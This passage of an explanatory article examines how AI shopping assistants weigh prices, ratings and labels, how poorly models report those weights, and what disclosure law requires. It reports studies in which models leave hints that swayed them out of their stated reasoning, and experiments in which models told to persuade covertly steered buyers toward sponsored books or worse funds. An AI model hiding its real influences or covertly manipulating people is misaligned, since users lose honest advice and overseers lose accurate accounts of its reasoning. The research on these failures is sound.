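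When Pampers cost less than Huggies, GPT-4o almost always chose them. At 34 cents it chose them about half the time, and at higher prices generally less often. The researchers then asked GPT-4o for the probability that it would choose each option, and its answer for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. At the lowest prices, this was about 50 percentage points too low. Anyone relying on these answers would have concluded that price hardly mattered.

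Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to put their choice probabilities into words, as people often are. GPT-4o may also have taken the question to be about shoppers in general instead of its own next answer. Even its choices depended on the response format. Demand for Pampers changed more abruptly with price when GPT-4o had to answer in a single word than when it could answer in a sentence.

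Auditors can read the token probabilities at the point where the model outputs its choice, instead of asking it to report its weights. At temperature 1, these probabilities average out to the actual choice rates. In this experiment, they gave estimates of price sensitivity as accurate as those from counting choices, with about a twentieth as many runs. The method works only if the provider returns the probabilities.

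### General principles

People may also ask an assistant about its principles, such as whether it cares about the environment. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions, each asked in ten wordings, with their choices in specific situations. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general answers and the specific choices by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

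Many of these differences are not contradictions. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of the specific cases, a car can save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. A model can accept the first trade and reject the second without being inconsistent. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the specific case, the model chooses a partner while playing Peter, who earns $80,000, so its answer is a choice made in a role rather than a belief about people. The averages also use the absolute size of each difference, so random variation in the answers raises them.

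The study does show that a principle is a poor substitute for a weight, because "I value sustainability" is compatible with paying either $1 or $60 more for a certified hotel.

### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

Most users never ask for weights, so what a model discloses on its own matters too. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to new questions, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

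In later studies, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

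Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgment rates from 40% to 90%. The models acknowledged a user's suggestion 54% of the time and an answer attributed to themselves 36% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87% of the private reasoning but about 29% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognize the influence and suppress it, but final answers are also much shorter, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

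The newest models still have this problem. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested 30 models and found that all of them, including Claude Fable 5, still followed some wrong hints. Anthropic's documentation had suggested that its recent models no longer used hints enough for the test to work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely acknowledged them. However, the newer closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out an acknowledgment.

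The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model decides what counts as an acknowledgment. The Redwood researchers found far fewer acknowledgments in the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning transcripts when they used an older Claude model as the judge instead of a newer one. They also couldn't reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1.

Like list position, a hint is not a good reason for the choice, so these tests help explain why position hardly ever appears in the reasons Baig and colleagues collected. They are much weaker evidence of how accurately a model describes the influence of a rating or a price, which it has no obvious reason to leave out.

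*Biases in the Blind Spot* applies a similar test to decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Several models favoured female or Black job applicants by about 3 to 5 percentage points, much as the models in the doctor audit favoured female names, and seldom gave gender or race as a reason. When changing only a loan applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model cited religion 12% of the time. The search keeps only factors that a model cites in at most 30% of the decisions they reverse, so it can show that unmentioned influences exist, but not how common they are among all influences.

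### How well do people know their own weights?

People make similar mistakes. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by naming a plausible cause instead of observing the real one.

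Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may have affected the shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers inspected the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed no worse than their current favorite, they were right to deny that they had chosen a pair because of its position. A similar objection could apply to a model that reads listings in order.

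Other psychologists have compared stated and revealed weights. Participants judge many cases, such as the prospects of different shares, and then divide 100 points among the cues according to how much they think each one mattered. A regression of their judgments on the cues gives the revealed weights. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found that people overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they depend on a few major ones.

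Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later questioned whether this shows a lack of self-knowledge. They showed participants sets of weights estimated from different people's judgments and asked them to find their own. Participants did so far more often than chance, so they may know their own policy but have trouble expressing it in numbers. An auditor could run the same test on the twelve models in the hotel audit by showing each one all twelve sets of weights without names. A model guessing at random would pick its own set about one time in twelve.

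More recent studies of people have produced better results, with correlations between stated and revealed weights of up to about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with their models' correlation of roughly 0.75, but the models reached that only after practice with correct answers. Without it, they reached 0.40 to 0.54.

Some gaps between stated and measured priorities come from the measurements, not from poor self-knowledge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that how well people's ratings of AI responses matched their stated priorities depended on the measure used for each quality they named. Most of the automatic text measures corresponded only weakly to what people perceived, and the reasons people gave for particular choices matched their perceptions better than they matched the measured features. A hotel audit avoids much of this problem because a rating of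 4.7 or a price of $189 is exact, even if the wording of a stated reason is not.

### What could explain the gap

Models may report their weights poorly because the part that produces explanations has no access to them. The smaller Qwen3 models fit this account, since they learned to choose well without learning to report. GPT-4o fits it less well, because practice with other agents greatly improved its reports, so it must have had some access to information that it wasn't using.

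Training may also teach models to give acceptable reasons. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters are likely to prefer "it has excellent reviews" to "it was first in the list". This would explain why models leave out position and gender, and why Young found more acknowledgments in the private reasoning than in the answers. But the Redwood researchers found that all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models mainly hid improper influences. Young cites a study of logic puzzles with an even larger gap, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

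This pattern makes more sense if models build explanations after settling on an answer. When a hint points to the right answer, the model can usually find a good argument for it without citing the hint. But there are few good arguments for a wrong answer, so the hint may be the only support available. Part of the difference has a simpler cause, which is that a model may solve a question on the second attempt without using the correct hint. When the researchers removed the questions that a model sometimes solved unaided, the typical gap shrank from 34 points to 19.

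If this account is right, a hotel recommendation can easily omit what influenced it, because almost any hotel has some merit to cite. Asking for the reason before the choice may not prevent this, because the network may favour a hotel before writing the first word.

The random-weight method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model to use random weights for list position, the doctor's gender, and ordinary attributes such as the fee, then ask it to report them all. If it reported the fee's weight accurately but not those for position or gender, a general lack of access could not explain the errors, and training towards acceptable answers would be the likelier cause. If it reported all the weights badly, lack of access would be more plausible. The researchers could also ask for the weights before showing any options, when the model has no choice to justify. More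 accurate answers then would suggest that having to defend a choice distorts the explanation.

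## What do undisclosed weights mean for buyers, sellers and the law?

Experiments with human participants have shown that when a company instructs an assistant to promote certain products, the assistant can change what people choose and even lead them to a plainly worse option. It is much less clear whether the ordinary weights measured in the audits harm anyone, because the audits have no human buyers.

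### Sponsored e-books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A program randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect. One group used a search engine. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

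| | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To calculate the detection score, take the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, then average it across participants. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero, as most people did. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive model reported any bias, but those who did could usually name the right book.

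Placing sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion by the models raised the share of people who picked one by 34 percentage points. The models praised the sponsored books and added caveats to the others. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of these caveats, but the researchers didn't randomize the tactics, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused those choices.

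The rate was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. The groups with and without labels were in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so this comparison is slightly weaker than the others.

### Were the buyers worse off?

After participants chose a book, Salvi and colleagues offered each of them $1 in place of it. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and no difference between groups was significant. The researchers conclude that the models created genuine conviction.

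This is weak evidence that nobody lost out. With about 400 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more. Persuasion diverted about a third of the participants, so the share keeping the book would have had to fall by about 27 points among them for the study to detect it reliably, for example from 35% to 8%. The offer also tests only whether a book is worth more than $1 to the reader. A reader who values the sponsored book at $3 and would have valued another at $6 keeps the book but is $3 worse off.

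When participants learned which books were sponsored and could decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by a non-significant 1 point in the search group. Some people may have realized they had chosen badly, but others may have resented the manipulation.

Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, measured a more concrete cost. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search. Those who used a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards expensive products spent the most, over €1 more on average. The products had similar Amazon ratings in every group, so Zac and Gal conclude that people got no better quality for the extra money. The experiment measured the higher spending directly, but the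 lack of better quality is an inference from Amazon ratings, which are a crude measure. A better T-shirt can easily have the same rating as a cheaper one.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that track the same index but charge different fees. If an investor pays in *x* each period, a fund that takes a fee *β* from every payment and a share *α* of the final value returns

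$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha) \times \text{growth of the index}.$$

Suppose fund A charges $1 per payment and 8% at the end, and fund B charges $4 and 2%. For payments of $100, A leaves 99 × 0.92 = 91.1 and B leaves 96 × 0.98 = 94.1, each multiplied by the same growth. B is therefore better whatever the market does. (For payments below $50, A would be better.)

A chatbot told to promote the better of two funds raised the share of people who chose that fund by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When told to promote the worse fund, it lowered the share who chose the better one by 29.3 points. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. It also steered people more effectively than human advisers who earned a commission.

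All the clear harm in these studies comes from models that researchers had instructed to steer people. The audits measure weights that nobody is known to have chosen, and harm from those weights is only inferred. A model that favours the first hotel in a random list will sometimes recommend a worse one, but this hurts a traveller only if they follow the advice and would have chosen better without it. People have position biases too, so an assistant with imperfect weights could still help many of them choose better.

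### Sellers who write for the model

Sellers can already adapt to the models. Allouah and colleagues tested this in their mock store by having a second model rewrite one product's description in each category. They gave it the product's features and every competitor's market share, and told it not to invent anything. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the new text. The product gained between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on the shopping model.

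A typical seller would gain much less than that. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, and the rest gained 9 to 24 points. If the averages count each category equally, the two successful products account for most of GPT-4.1's and Gemini's average gains and all of Claude's. The study also rewrote only one product's description at a time. Any share that product gained came from the other seven, so the advantage could shrink or vanish if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions.

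A rewrite can raise a product's market share by bringing out a feature that buyers care about, or by adding a phrase that the model happens to favor, as when a sentence about a printed serial number led GPT-4o to choose a product. A higher share therefore doesn't show that the new text is more informative, and a false claim could raise sales just as a true one could.

An experiment could separate these effects by testing four versions of each description: the original, one that adds new facts in plain words, one that restates the original facts in persuasive words, and one that does both. A gain from the new facts alone would suggest that the model had lacked information, while a gain from the wording alone would suggest gaming. Someone would still have to check that the new facts are true and matter to buyers.

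### Who gains from an overweighted signal

If models give too much weight to eco-certificates, certified hotels gain at the expense of equally green hotels that haven't paid for one. The bodies that issue certificates also gain, because they can charge more. In the hotel audit, the models picked certified hotels almost twice as often as uncertified ones. If every hotel got certified, that advantage would disappear, but they would all be paying the fee.

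The comparison with human travellers gave some evidence that models overweight eco-labels, but no evidence that they overweight the number of reviews. If they did overweight it, they would favour large and long-established hotels. A hotel with 300 rooms collects reviews ten times as fast as one with 30 if the same share of guests write them. The advantage could also grow, since recommendations bring guests, who write more reviews.

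### What the companies say

When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance to the user. It listed five factors, without weights, for choosing between merchants that sell the same product: availability, price, quality, whether the merchant is the main seller and whether the merchant offers the checkout. The last factor deserves an independent test because OpenAI planned to charge merchants a fee on purchases made through the checkout.

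In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what the assistant says. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertisements or paid product placement. Google had already begun showing labelled advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search.

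These are promises, and companies can change their policies. Salvi and colleagues point out that the industry had called advertising in chats a "last resort" before companies began to experiment with it. Outsiders could test a promise that advertisements don't affect answers. A seller with many similar products could advertise a random half of them and check whether the assistant recommends those more often. But even if a company keeps its promise, buyers and sellers won't know how much weight the assistant gives to price or ratings.

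### What EU law requires

Three sets of EU rules require some companies to describe how they rank things. They date from before shopping assistants became common.

| Rule | Who has to disclose | What and where |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 (since 2020) | Marketplaces and booking sites that connect businesses with consumers | The main ranking parameters and the reasons for their relative importance, in the terms for sellers |
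| | Search engines | The main parameters and their relative importance, in a public description |
| Consumer rules added by Directive 2019/2161 (since 2022) | Online marketplaces, and traders that let consumers search offers from different sellers, except search engines | The main parameters and their relative importance, on a page easily reached from the results |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 (since 2024) | Online platforms that use recommender systems, except small firms | The main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance and any options to change them, in the terms of service |

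Directive 2019/2161 also bans search results that hide paid placement. Article 5 requires marketplaces and search engines to explain how payment can affect ranking. It doesn't require them to publish their algorithms or details that would help people manipulate the results in ways that harm consumers.

None of these rules was written for chat assistants, so whether they apply depends on definitions. An assistant that searches the whole web probably counts as a search engine. One that searches a catalogue of offers from different sellers fits better under the consumer rule, which covers queries in any form. An assistant that answers from memory may fall outside both rules. Article 27 covers services that publish information for their users. A private chat doesn't do this, but the article would cover a marketplace with a built-in assistant.

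The European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. Such a position normally leads to negotiations with the European Parliament, so Article 5 of the regulation is probably still in force in December 2026. The consumer rule exempts search engines on the assumption that Article 5 covers them. If Article 5 were repealed and the exemption stayed, assistants that search the web might not have to describe their ranking at all.

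The consumer rules may change too. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which contains the duty on traders that let consumers search. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the directive's substance and let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements. It would also ban online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour.

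This ban could plausibly cover an assistant told to talk down every book without a sponsor, but it is harder to apply to a model that learned a preference for eco-labels in training. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal still needs to be examined. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the proposal, which would apply only a year after entering into force.

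### The UK and the US

The UK kept the Platform-to-Business Regulation when it left the EU but did not have to adopt Directive 2019/2161. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading actions and omissions, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google's search business a special status that lets the CMA set rules for how Google treats other firms. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

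The US has no general federal law that requires companies to disclose ranking parameters. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and since 2002 it has told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from others. A company would therefore run a legal risk if it secretly took money for its assistant's recommendations, but probably not if the assistant gave a lot of undisclosed weight to eco-labels, unless the company had claimed otherwise.

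### Could the assistant's own explanation meet the duty?

A stated reason explains one recommendation to one user, but the EU rules require a general description of the main parameters and their relative importance, which sellers or consumers can read without asking for a recommendation. A reason such as "It has excellent reviews and a fair price" doesn't show how much each factor counted. Stated reasons also match measured weights only roughly, so collecting thousands of them would not give an accurate description of relative importance.

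A company could have the model describe its weights in general and publish the answer. But models' descriptions of their own weights are only moderately accurate, and the company would be responsible for any errors. An inaccurate explanation might itself be a misleading practice. It is unclear whether consumer law would cover a stated reason that is true of the hotel but isn't why the model recommended it.

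### Could a repeated audit?

A conjoint audit measures relative importance directly, which makes it a much better basis for disclosure. A company could publish how often its assistant picks hotels at each tested rating and price. This would be more useful to a hotel than a list of factors or a single importance share for each signal.

The audit would have to cover which hotels the search finds as well as the final choice. The company, unlike outsiders, can record those search results. The description would need separate figures for common kinds of request, and new figures whenever the model changes. Repeating an audit of about 3,000 choice sets after each update would be a small expense for a large company.

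Article 5 and Article 27 also require companies to give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, which an audit can't provide. Engineers who set the weights in a ranking formula can explain their choices, but if a model learned its weights in training, the company may not know why they turned out as they did. Regulators would have to decide whether accurate measurements are enough.

An audit with fixed requests can also miss influence that comes earlier in a conversation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) gives the example of an assistant that asks whether comfort or battery life matters more in a pair of headphones. The buyer says comfort, and the assistant recommends the more comfortable pair. That recommendation is right if the buyer cares most about comfort but wrong if they care most about a third feature the assistant never asked about,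 and the conversation looks the same in both cases.

In Li's simulation, one model asked the questions and another made the recommendation. Telling the first to ask only about the sponsored product's strengths raised that product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%, even though the second had no information about the sponsor. Telling the first model only that the platform would benefit had no effect. The test used 40 artificial cases and no real shoppers, so it shows that this steering is possible, but not that any company does it. To detect it, an auditor would have to give simulated buyers fixed preferences, let the assistant ask its own questions, randomize which product is sponsored, and check whether the buyers still get the product that suits them best.
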